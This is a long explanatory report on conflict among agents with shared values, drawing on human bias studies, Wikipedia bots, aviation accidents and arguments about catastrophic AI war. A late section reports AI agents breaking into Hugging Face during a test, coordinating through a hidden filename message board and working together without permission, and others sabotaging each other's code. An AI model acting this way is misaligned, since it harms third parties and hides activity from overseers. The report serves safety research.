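A role can bias people even when they have no stake in the result. *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) studied 391 law students in a classroom version of a US Supreme Court case about insider trading. In each group of three, one student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant and one played the judge, with roles assigned at random.

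After the argument, the students predicted in an anonymous survey which side would win in the Supreme Court. More than 50 per cent of those who had argued for the government expected it to win, compared with less than 20 per cent of those who had argued for the defendant. The figure for the judges was in between. Spamann points out that at least one side must have been wrong on average, since the government had only one true probability of winning.

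Most of the students had received their roles no more than about 40 minutes earlier. In one semester they had five days to prepare, and the bias was smaller, although that class also read much more about the case. In two other semesters, half the students saw a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The reminder had no detectable effect.

This is closer to the situation of agents with shared values, because the students gained nothing if their side won. Suppose a company wants to hear both sides, so it asks agent A to make the case for the launch and agent B to look for reasons against it. Without these roles, both would have put the chance of success at 50 per cent. The thresholds in the launch example were 70 and 30 per cent, so if the roles move A to 75 per cent and B to 25, the roles will cause a fight, because each agent will prefer a fight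 with even odds to yielding.

Spamann's study doesn't show whether people would go that far, because the students only made predictions. They did not have to negotiate, and they could not act on what they believed.

Making people think about specific evidence against their own side may work better than reminding them to be neutral. The business students who listed weaknesses had to think about such evidence, while the law students only had to keep the reminder in mind. The comparison is loose, because one experiment was about the size of an award and the other was about a point of law.

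### Taking the other side for biased

People who disagree also need to explain why the other side is wrong. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Each group counted more fouls by the opposing team than that team's own supporters did. A student who thinks she simply counted what happened will probably conclude that the other side's count is biased.

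In another of the lawsuit experiments, the researchers told people about the bias before they negotiated. This did not reduce the bias or help them settle. People expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

If both sides think this way, each discounts what the other reports, so talking becomes less useful. If A's report on the launch was honest, B's refusal to believe it looks to A like bias.

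In *When Disagreement Gets Ugly* (2008), the psychologists Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin connect these judgements to escalation. They found that people saw those who disagreed with them as biased, which helped explain why they chose more aggressive ways of dealing with them. People also responded more aggressively when the experimenters led them to see an adversary as biased. Kennedy and Pronin call this a spiral because people who responded aggressively then looked more biased themselves, and less deserving of cooperation.

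An experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) suggests how a false suspicion can produce evidence for itself. In Autor's account, some participants stole $100 from a cabinet on the experimenters' instructions, while others only knocked on the door of the room. Interrogators then questioned them, having been told both to get a confession and to judge correctly who was guilty. The experimenters told some interrogators that 80 per cent of suspects were guilty and others that 20 per cent were.

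Interrogators who expected guilt were more likely to find it. They also reported putting more pressure on innocent suspects than on guilty ones, perhaps because an innocent person's denials looked like stubbornness. People who listened to recordings of the interviews judged 40 per cent of suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt and 30 per cent when the interrogator had expected innocence, though a difference this size could plausibly be chance. Suspects whose interrogators expected guilt also sounded more defensive.

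These studies examine how disagreement or suspicion leads to hostile treatment, which the hidden-profile experiments leave out. They do not show that people would be as hostile to someone they knew shared their goal, because the interrogators and suspects had opposite aims, and people who disagree about politics or policy often differ in their values as well as their beliefs.

### What might carry over to AI agents

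Language models learn from text that people wrote, including legal arguments, negotiations and quarrels, so they may have learned some of people's habits. But developers then train them further, which can change those habits, and a model can behave like a person for a different reason. Each result therefore needs to be tested separately on AI agents.

The failure to pool facts has the most direct evidence in AI agents, since most of the models in Anthropic's fact-pooling test did about as badly as the students. The cause may differ, because Stasser and Titus partly blame memory, whereas an AI agent with a short document in front of it can list every fact in it. Groups of Mythos 5 agents usually chose correctly, so the failure is not inevitable. A simple precaution would be to make every agent list its facts before any agent states a preference.

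There is less reason to assume that role-induced bias carries over to AI agents, because the business students wanted good grades and an agent may want nothing comparable. But Spamann's students were biased without any reward. People also settled less often when they learned their role before seeing the evidence, and developers usually tell an agent whom it works for before they give it any evidence.

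The effect of assigning a role before rather than after the evidence is read would be easier to test on AI agents than on people. A researcher could give one copy of a model its role before the case file and another copy the same role afterwards, then compare their predictions. The same person cannot be tested both ways, because they cannot forget the file and read it again. This method could also show whether listing the weaknesses of a plan brings two agents' probabilities closer together or only makes the agents sound more balanced.

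Perceived bias is the hardest of the three to apply to AI agents. The agents that fought over the backend also assumed each other had bad intentions, but people's suspicions may depend on pride or on confidence in their own objectivity, and it is unclear whether AI agents have anything equivalent. An agent might instead suspect sabotage because its training included many examples of attacks on computer systems and few of colleagues with conflicting orders. If so, telling it who else is working on the machine might help more than teaching it about bias.

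## Recorded conflicts between systems and organisations with a common purpose

Conflicts outside the laboratory can do real damage, but the well-documented ones are not a representative sample, because investigators write reports about crashes and not about flights that land safely. These cases can show how a conflict arose and what ended it, but not how often systems with a common purpose come into conflict. Wikipedia is an exception because its software records every edit, so researchers can count peaceful interactions as well as conflicts.

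### Wikipedia's bots

Volunteers write programs called bots that edit Wikipedia automatically, for example by repairing links or removing vandalism. Taha Yasseri, who studied them, told the Oxford Internet Institute in *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* that the bots all share the goal of improving the encyclopedia. Yet they often undo each other's edits.

In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues counted reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of an article, in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. The table compares bots that reverted bots with people who reverted people in the English edition.

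| | Bots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average reverts of others over the ten years | 105 | 3 |
| Reverts as a share of edits | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| Pairs in which each reverted the other at least once | 46% | 9% |

Bots on Wikipedia made more reverts than people only because they made far more edits. But they were more likely than people to revert each other in turn, typically about a month apart, and some of these exchanges went on for years. Most of the reverts involved links between language editions. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even bots designed to help can end up in continuous disagreement, probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

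Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, examined what bots were doing when they reverted each other. In one case, after editors renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, a bot called Xqbot updated a page that redirects readers to it. Nine months later, after the article was renamed again, DarknessBot changed the redirect back. Both bots were keeping the link correct as people changed their minds about the title, although in the log DarknessBot appears to be undoing Xqbot's work.

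In Geiger and Halfaker's data, which covered seven languages up to 2016, repairs to links of this kind and to links between languages made up 95.8 per cent of the bots' reverts of each other in articles. In 94 per cent of cases the reverted bot never responded on that page, and half of the reverts came more than 62 days after the original edit. Tsvetkova and colleagues found more retaliation partly because they counted two bots as reverting each other even when the reverts were on different pages. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that conflict accounted for at most 4 per cent of the reverts, and probably about 0.5 per cent. Both had worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, but they published their data and code so that others could check the result.

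They also found some real fights.

| Bots | What they fought over | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| RussBot and Cydebot | Which of two names for a category was the current one | RussBot's developer noticed and corrected the page that RussBot relied on |
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Two ways of writing the same link | Someone told a developer after two and a half years |
| AnomieBOT and CyberBot II | References that CyberBot II damaged because of a bug | CyberBot II's developer switched it off and fixed it |
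| Mathbot and several link-repairing bots | Whether lists of mathematical topics could link to forwarding pages | Two months of debate among editors, then a compromise |

RussBot and Cydebot came closest to a disagreement about facts. Editors had voted to change the category "Super NES games" to the console's full name. An administrator gave Cydebot the new name but forgot to update the page that RussBot checked. Each bot then moved articles to the category that was correct according to its own information, and the conflict ended once both had the same information.

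The last fight in the table began as a disagreement among people about how to organise the encyclopedia. Mathbot's developer thought a complete index would help mathematics editors, while others thought it broke the rules for articles. After 17,500 words of argument, they agreed that Mathbot would follow the rules in the public lists and keep separate lists for the editors.

These fights did little damage. The worst was between AnomieBOT and CyberBot II, which reverted each other 396 times, mostly over references in 15 articles. Anyone can restore an old version of a Wikipedia page, every bot has an operator who must answer complaints, and any administrator can block a bot. Wikipedia's editors had already noticed and settled every fight that Geiger and Halfaker found.

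### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying west and a Boeing 757 cargo jet flying north were approaching the same point at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects other aircraft and instructs pilots to climb or descend if a collision is close. The two units coordinate, so if one instructs its crew to climb, the other instructs its crew to descend.

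BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down. TCAS tells its crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend |
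| 29 | The controller, who does not know about the TCAS instructions, tells the Tupolev again to descend |
| 13 | The 757's crew reports that it is descending on TCAS's instruction, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The controller expected the 757 to stay level at 36,000 feet. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed beneath. The planes would also have missed each other if the Tupolev had climbed while the 757 descended. Like the couple who lost each other in Schelling's department store, the crews needed to settle on the same plan, but they collided because one followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

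The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's instruction had come first, and the BFU thinks the crew believed the problem was solved. They took the controller's second instruction as confirmation, but it was not independent evidence because he did not know that the 757 was also descending.

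Their manuals did not clearly settle the matter. One passage described air traffic control as the main system for avoiding collisions, and another prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction. In training objectives from 1997, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had already called for pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller (quoted in ICAO, 2002). BFU found the international rules as a whole incomplete and partly contradictory.

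The BFU also blames how the controller's employer ran the night shift. The controller was working alone at two desks while a colleague rested, and part of his warning system was switched off for maintenance. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by telephone.

Seventeen months before the collision over Überlingen, two aircraft nearly collided in a similar way in Japan. *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2004) reports that a controller meant to tell a DC-10 to descend but gave the instruction to a Boeing 747 by mistake. TCAS then instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain had already started down and feared that his aircraft would stall if he pulled up, so he kept descending, as did the DC-10. The 747 passed just below the DC-10. The two aircraft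 were carrying 677 people. The final report on the incident came out eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

In August 2002, ICAO then urged governments to ensure that pilots never manoeuvred against a TCAS instruction, even if a controller told them to. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains that a controller may not know that TCAS has issued an instruction. Since November 2003, ICAO's procedures have required pilots to follow TCAS rather than the controller unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Controllers must not try to change an aircraft's path once its pilot reports a TCAS instruction. BFU also recommended sending TCAS instructions to controllers automatically, since the 757's crew had needed 23 seconds to report theirs.

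The new rule sets in advance whose plan to carry out, even if the pilot and the controller disagree about which is better. This is the kind of remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose for the unilateralist's curse. It also works without discussion, which matters when there are 36 seconds left. However, the rule was issued without a count of how often controllers and TCAS had conflicted harmlessly. ICAO mentions many events in which the system had made flying safer, but such events do not lead to reports as detailed as the BFU's.

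### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Tupolev's crew over Überlingen knew that they had two conflicting instructions, but the pilots of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, struggled in October 2018 to counteract a system that their manuals did not describe.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose more likely to rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS. If a sensor showed the nose at too high an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could move the stabiliser back with a switch, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released it.

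On flight 610, the sensor's readings were about 20 degrees too high. The pilots could tell that the aircraft was not about to stall, but MCAS responded to the false readings by trimming the nose down. The captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who corrected it less, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died, according to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), an account of the Indonesian investigators' final report.

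MCAS operated as though the sensor could not be wrong, although it had no beliefs. A Bayesian agent that gave some probability to a faulty sensor would have raised that probability each time the pilots trimmed the other way. MCAS did not do this, and it did not use the second sensor on the other side of the nose. The pilots had evidence that could have ended the conflict, but they had no way to make the software use it.

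According to the Indonesian investigators' report, quoted in the Anchorage Daily News article *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), Boeing and the regulators had not adequately considered that MCAS might cause a loss of control. They had relied on assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction that turned out to be wrong. In the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), a former head of accident investigation at the US regulator said the report confirmed an unsafe design and inadequate oversight. The investigators also listed faults in maintenance and in the crew's handling of the emergency.

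The same aircraft had developed the same fault the day before. The crew on that flight switched off the electric trim, so MCAS could no longer move the stabiliser, and landed safely. In March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew also switched off the electric trim but could not move the stabiliser by hand, apparently because the aircraft was flying too fast. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the total for the two accidents to 346.

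Aviation authorities around the world grounded the 737 MAX, and it did not return to service in the United States until the end of 2020. Boeing had by then changed MCAS to use both sensors, as AirlineRatings reports in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The new version does not act if their readings differ too much. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't push harder than the pilots can pull. These changes gave the software better information and limited what it could do if that information was still wrong.

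The bots and aircraft systems had no interests of their own, so these cases are unusually clear examples of conflict without a difference in aims. They support the claim that systems with a common purpose can work destructively against each other when they have separate information and cannot communicate. But none of these systems could weigh a fight against the alternatives the way A and B do in the launch example, so the cases are not evidence that agents who understand each other's position would choose to fight.

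### The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic

An organisation's founders can explain themselves to each other, but they can also misrepresent what they want. OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as its first co-chairs. In May 2015, Altman had argued in an email to Musk that people would almost certainly develop advanced AI anyway, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. The email later became evidence in a lawsuit between them.

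By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they would need far more money than donors would give. They discussed setting up a company but fell out over who would control it. Two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Elon Musk that he shared their aim of preventing anyone from using AI to become a dictator, but that the structure he proposed could let him become one. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a non-profit. He left the board in 2018, founded a rival AI company, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024.

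Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that some safety research requires access to the most capable models, but acknowledges that building them could speed up a dangerous technology. Dario Amodei has said that he left because it was more productive to pursue his own vision with people he trusted than to argue with someone else's vision.

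Disagreement about strategy can explain much of this. Someone who thinks advanced AI is coming soon, and that most developers will be careless, has a reason to build it first and more carefully. If several people reason this way and each trusts their own judgement most, they will found competing organisations, and each new competitor gives the others another reason to hurry.

A less flattering explanation is that the founders wanted money, status or control. Musk and OpenAI each say they acted on their beliefs and accuse the other of self-interest. In his lawsuit, Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its mission for profit. OpenAI replies that Musk wanted control himself and is now trying to hold back a competitor.

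The documents do not settle which explanation is right. Founding statements are weak evidence, since a founder who wanted only money would also promise to benefit humanity. The emails are better evidence because the senders were not writing for the public, but each side chose which ones to present. The emails suggest that the split with Musk was not mainly about facts, since both sides agreed that OpenAI needed a great deal of money and that nobody should have sole control of advanced AI. But they did not trust each other's motives, much like the good agents in the earlier example who strike because each fears that the other is hostile. One side's suspicions may have been correct.

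The founders competed for researchers and customers, and Musk also went to court. It is hard to judge how much harm this did, because the contest, unlike the bots' fights, has not ended, and no one can observe how the years since 2015 would have gone if the founders had stayed together. Competition may have made developers rush, but a single organisation could have made worse mistakes, with no rival in a position to do better.

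### When agents should have disagreed

A collection of conflicts leaves out cases where conflict would have been better than what happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. They were supposed to work separately, but Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how they set up a hidden message board using filenames in a system they had broken into. They shared methods of attack and began calling themselves a swarm. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same.

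Writing on 26 August, Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the attack, though outside investigators had not finished their work. The agents were trying to get the answers to the test, and they had no need to fight each other because one agent's success did not hurt another's chances.

The attack harmed Hugging Face. If some of the agents had thought it was wrong and blocked the others, the agents would have been in conflict, but the outcome would probably have been better.

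No agent seems to have objected, and Anderson suggests this is because the agents on the message board were not a random sample. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Going along with the group may then have helped the agents justify what they were already inclined to do. OpenAI also believes that training its models to work under the direction of other agents contributed. Anderson calls some of his claims speculative, partly because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

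Anderson also describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5, like OpenAI's agents, worked together without permission. The Mythos copies used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs.

Developers might respond by training agents to keep to their own task when a group presses them to join something else. Anderson warns that this could make agents too determined to finish their task and more likely to sabotage anyone in their way. Such persistence might have been useful in July, but the three Claude agents that fought over one program were also unwilling to give up their assignments.

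## Arguments about whether such conflicts could be catastrophic

No conflict between AI agents has yet done damage on the scale of a war, and the argument that one could is about systems more powerful than today's. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni give a detailed version of this argument in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, the series of posts that includes Clifton's definition of costly conflict.

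Clifton and colleagues' examples include a "flash war" between AGIs that ruins humanity's future. They assume that the expected losses from such wars are large enough to be worth studying, and say they won't argue for this. They claim only that even if developers succeed in making AIs that try to do what people want, those AIs might start wars that the same people would have rejected.

### Two things have to go wrong

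The argument is in the last post of the series, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022). It covers only conflicts that an overseer, the person an AI acts for, would not on reflection have endorsed at the time she deployed the AI, so it excludes wars that the overseers really want. The timing matters because an AI could change her mind afterwards, even without meaning to.

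Intent-aligned AIs can end up in such a conflict only if they either lack some ability they need to cooperate or misunderstand what their overseers want. Consulting the overseers must also fail to prevent the conflict.

The first condition could hold because of decisions developers make early in the development of powerful AI. Methods that let AIs prove what they know or bind themselves to a deal may be risky to adopt while rivals are catching up. Developers might therefore choose designs that can't use these methods, and be stuck with those designs when a serious dispute arises. An AI might also commit itself too early, in the kind of race that Kokotajlo describes.

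An AI can misjudge how bad its overseer would consider a particular conflict, or how she would want to think through a hard bargaining problem. Suppose B believes its overseer would put the damage from the fight over the launch at 20, when she would put it at 40. B fights, because with damage of 20, fighting is worth −50 to it and yielding is worth −60. By the overseer's figure, fighting is worth −70, so B should have yielded.

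Asking the overseer first would prevent this fight, and the Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that an intent-aligned AI should check before doing anything irreversible. This safeguard might fail if an earlier catastrophe had left the overseers unable to intervene. It might also fail if the AI had unintentionally distorted their judgement, so that they approved a conflict they would once have rejected. For instance, an overseer who knows a rival only through her own AI's reports will probably share that AI's mistakes about it.

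A dispute would end in a war that the overseers would have rejected if the AIs could not cooperate and consultation with the overseers also failed. These two failures have common causes. Time pressure makes an AI more likely to commit too early and less likely to ask first, and an AI that misunderstands its overseer may not realise that it has anything to ask. If each failure occurred in one dispute in ten, independently of the other, one dispute in a hundred would end in such a war. If consultation instead failed in half of the disputes where the AIs could not cooperate, the figure would be one in twenty.

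### A war in which everyone means well

In an online debate among people concerned with AI safety, one participant described how such a war might happen:

1. The leaders of two powers hand over most military decisions to AI systems, wrongly believing that the systems are extremely competent at making them.
2. The systems commit themselves to retaliating at the slightest provocation. They tell their leaders about these commitments and persuade them, in good faith, that this is the best strategy.
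3. Something triggers the commitments, and fighting breaks out.
4. The leaders can't intervene in time, or think their best chance is to keep relying on the AIs. Each AI remains unsure how determined the other is, and they fight on until humanity is extinct or civilisation has collapsed for good.

At every step, leaders and AIs think they are doing what is best for their own side. The two sides may want different things, but both would have preferred almost any settlement to this result.

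Another participant found it hard to believe that leaders would give such incompetent systems complete and irreversible control. He argued that an AI that can run a nuclear arsenal should also be able to forecast the risk of doing so, and that an aligned one would tell its leaders. They would have strong reasons to listen, because a catastrophe would kill them too. He added that bargaining is feasible because a few governments hold most of the world's economic and military power, and that these governments are far enough ahead of everyone else to be somewhat cautious. They have also avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. He conceded that this could change if AI allowed small companies or countries to match the great powers.

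The first participant replied that leaders may misjudge their AI systems. If an AI is better than people in many fields, leaders may assume it is also better at avoiding war, especially if competition leaves little time to check. Governments have relied on overconfident military bureaucracies before.

The disagreement is largely about whether an AI that is good at fighting would also be good at predicting when its own strategy will fail. A weather forecaster can learn how accurate its rain forecasts are because it soon finds out whether they were right, but no AI can yet have learned from past wars between AIs. It could practise in simulations, but these might repeat its mistakes about how a real opponent would react. The objection that a capable AI would foresee failure is stronger if leaders need only a rough warning, since even a 2 per cent annual risk of extinction should make them reconsider.

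### What would make the losses very large

In the launch example, an agent fights if its chance of winning times what it thinks is at stake exceeds the damage from fighting, so agents will accept more damage when the stakes are higher. The table assumes even odds of winning and a project that would add as much to the common good if it worked as it would take away if it failed.

| Amount the project adds or takes away | Estimates of success | Damage above which at least one agent yields |
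|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% and 20% | 30 |
| 100,000 | 90% and 20% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 55% and 45% | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 51% and 49% | 1,000 |

Sharing values doesn't put a fixed limit on the damage. These agents fully count harm to bystanders, which a selfish agent might ignore. But they also count the benefit to everyone of preventing a mistake, so an agent that thinks humanity's survival is at stake could accept enormous losses to prevail. The last two rows show that near-agreement greatly reduces the losses agents would accept, though agents with almost the same estimates could still accept losses equal to 1 per cent of a very large amount.

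Speed makes it harder to stop a conflict before it does serious damage. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* discusses the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Researchers later concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Such programs have to act much faster than the people who oversee them, or they would lose to their competitors. The authorities can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but armies at war have no outside authority that could halt the fighting.

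Irreversible acts remove the chance to correct a mistake. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to deter an attack by guaranteeing nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were incapacitated. Once triggered, the system would have left little chance of stopping the launch. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that some threats are credible only if no person can intervene. This gives governments a reason to let machines decide whether to carry out such threats. In a network of agents, one agent's commitments could also trigger another's.

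The paper's examples are deliberately more modest than the catastrophes other researchers have imagined. Its evidence about military conflict comes from simulations. In Rivera and colleagues (2024), language models controlled eight nations, and all five models tested escalated in some form, even when they started from neutral conditions and had peaceful options. The nations had separate interests, and the models are older than those in Anthropic's experiments, where the newest models made peace far more often.

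### Bargaining between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to a conflict between people and AIs of roughly human-level power. He assumes that their goals conflict, so his case is related to conflict between agents that share values but is not an example of it.

He expects AIs and people to disagree about who would win a war, which can leave no settlement that both sides would accept. Tests of AI systems reveal little about how they would do in a war, nobody has fought such a war before, and people may refuse to believe that an AI could beat them. AIs and people may also draw different conclusions from the same data. AIs with very different designs could disagree with each other in the same way, even if their goals did not conflict.

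Goldstein's second concern is that AIs may quickly become more powerful. A side that expects to be weaker later may prefer to fight now, because it can't trust the other to keep today's bargain once the balance of power has shifted. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent such a shift. Bargains that would themselves shift power are especially hard to agree on. For example, if people persuade AIs to accept an off-switch, the AIs become weaker and may then have to accept worse terms on everything else.

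Shared values would not remove this problem. Suppose A and B postpone the launch for a year, and in that time A's chance of winning a fight rises from 50 to 90 per cent. Fighting will then be worth −74 to B and yielding −60, so B will yield. Fighting now is worth −50 to B if it settles the matter for good, so in that case B should fight now. A could promise not to use its new strength, but B knows that A will believe that breaking the promise does good.

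The third concern is that a war may not stay limited once it has begun. Schelling argued that enemies often stop at conspicuous lines, such as a coast or the first use of nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to notice them too. Goldstein doubts that people and AIs would have enough such lines in common, since AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, each side should show restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so.

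AIs with similar designs would probably find common limits with each other more easily than with people. If they also shared values, both would want to protect whatever neither plan needed to destroy. A and B might therefore be able to fight over the launch without destroying the rest of the company. Goldstein's proposals include measuring AI capabilities better, capping how fast those capabilities grow, and giving AIs a place in democratic institutions.

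### Would capable agents find a settlement?

Agents clever enough to wage a devastating war should also be clever enough to see that both sides would prefer a settlement. They could consider more possible deals than any human diplomat and monitor whether both sides kept to the one they chose. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* accepts that AIs may be good at resolving conflicts, and expects failures among agents with the same goal to become rarer as AIs improve. It suggests a simple method for such agents: one announces what it will do and the others follow, since the leader has no reason to lie and the followers no reason to deviate.

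That method works if the agents also have the same probabilities. But if A announces a launch that B thinks will reduce the common good by 60, B has a reason to deviate. The paper warns that when agents' goals differ, greater capability can lead to worse outcomes, just as adults can stop children from fighting but still fight each other. The same is true of A and B, which share a goal but disagree about the probabilities.

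A and B already know how much a fight would destroy, but to prevent it they also need a binding coin toss or a test that both trust. Clifton's analysis of commitment and disclosure suggests that very capable agents may well have both. So the danger is greatest in a period when AIs can already do enormous damage but can't yet make reliable agreements. No one knows whether there would be such a period or how long it would last.

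### Leaving the problem to the AIs

If each AI is aligned with its own user, people could ask the AIs to design successors that cooperate. An argument from the same online debate is that even uncooperative AIs would have reason to do this, as long as they saw some chance that others would do the same.

Conditional programs like Tennenholtz's support this. Suppose A replaces itself with a program that accepts the coin toss only if B's program does too. A is then better off if B has made the same change and no worse off if B insists on its own plan. A therefore gains on average, however unlikely B is to have changed, provided that A loses nothing by making the change and the programs can read each other correctly.

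But a successor can inherit its designer's mistakes. An AI that misunderstands how its overseer feels about war will build the same misunderstanding into the next system. Two AIs could also design successors that cooperate on different terms, for example by following different rules of fairness. And asking an AI to design a successor doesn't remove a commitment that the AI has already made and can't undo.

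A related objection is that research on preventing such conflicts can wait, because AI assistants will soon do it much faster than people can. The Center on Long-Term Risk largely accepts this. It advises researchers to put off questions that assistants could answer later and to work on how to use those assistants safely. That work might produce a manual for overseers on how to keep their AIs from making bad commitments early on. Writing the manual seems hard to put off, since an overseer would need it before she first relied on an AI's advice about bargaining.

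AIs could also become misaligned before they can help with the research. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that developers might still be able to make such AIs less inclined to fight. For example, if developers train two AIs together and keep whichever earns the higher reward, each can do better by lowering the other's reward, so it may learn to want to harm others. Developers can avoid this form of training without knowing exactly what goals the AIs will acquire. Avoiding it is meant to keep AIs from acquiring hostile values, so it would not help two well-meaning agents that disagree about a launch.

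### AIs that are built alike

If most powerful AIs come from a few base models, they may find each other easy to understand. Some philosophers and decision theorists also argue that similar agents should cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even without an agreement. An agent's near-copy will probably make the same choice it does, and both do better if they cooperate than if they defect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists this reasoning among the possible ways to reduce conflict.

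In the launch example, this reasoning would lead both agents to offer the coin toss. But if A then loses, its similarity to B no longer gives it a reason to keep its word. A may be confident that B would have complied in its place, but B has won and has nothing to comply with, and A gets 0 by complying and 20 by fighting. To keep the agreement, the agents would have to follow the plan that looked best before the toss. Copies might do this if their developers had trained them to, but similarity alone doesn't guarantee it.

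A small difference in training can also bring similar agents into conflict. In an experiment reported in the same paper, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another by moving left, as in India. Although both were trying to let the vehicle through, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. A message about which side to use would probably have solved the problem, but drivers may not have time to send one.

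AIs with similar designs can also have different aims. In the Second World War, both sides had similar fighter planes and battleships. Two governments might likewise buy nearly identical AI generals and give them opposite orders. Even AIs with the same orders can share blind spots, so both might mistake an accident for an attack. The three copies of Claude that sabotaged each other's code all made this kind of mistake.

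### Deferring to others or asking a person

An agent with good values should be modest about its own judgement, especially if it knows the other agent also means well. Such modesty would often be enough to prevent a fight. If B gave A's view of the launch one-seventh of the weight and its own view the rest, it would put the chance of success at 30 per cent instead of 20. It would then have no reason to fight at the original damage of 20.

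When the stakes are higher, B has to give A's view more weight before it will yield. If the project could add or take away 1,000 and a fight still did only 20 in damage, B would have to raise its estimate to 48 per cent, which means giving A's view 40 per cent of the weight. B might reasonably refuse if it thought someone had tampered with A's data.

Agents can also stop and call in a person, as many of the newer Claude models did in the fight over the backend. This is probably the best practical answer for disputes that can wait a few hours. In the online debate, a sceptic asked why an aligned AI running a company would not just consult the board if things were going wrong. The reply was that the board might have told it to act without asking, because rival companies were moving faster. Each board might want all the companies to slow down but be unwilling to slow down alone.

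The AI also has to recognise which disputes need a person. Suppose it judges this correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. In a thousand serious disputes that all need a person, there is about a 63 per cent chance that it will fail to ask at least once, if its errors are independent. That need not end in disaster if the other agent asks a person, or if someone can undo the damage.

People may also approve the wrong decision. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recounts that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both crew members. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. A person is a real safeguard only if she has enough time, enough independent information, and a way to stop the machines on both sides. US lawmakers have introduced legislation to require human oversight of decisions about nuclear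 strategy. This would address the most dangerous case, but not a conflict between AIs over power grids or financial systems.

### Estimates of the risk

None of these works gives a probability for a catastrophic conflict between AI agents with shared values. The nearest estimate comes from the online debate, where one participant saw at least a 10 per cent chance that a "race to the bottom" would end in human extinction this century. In that scenario, two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology as they compete. The same participant put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3 per cent at most, and had lowered both figures significantly over the previous three years. The sceptic in the debate thought that aligning each AI reasonably well with its own user would remove most of the risk.

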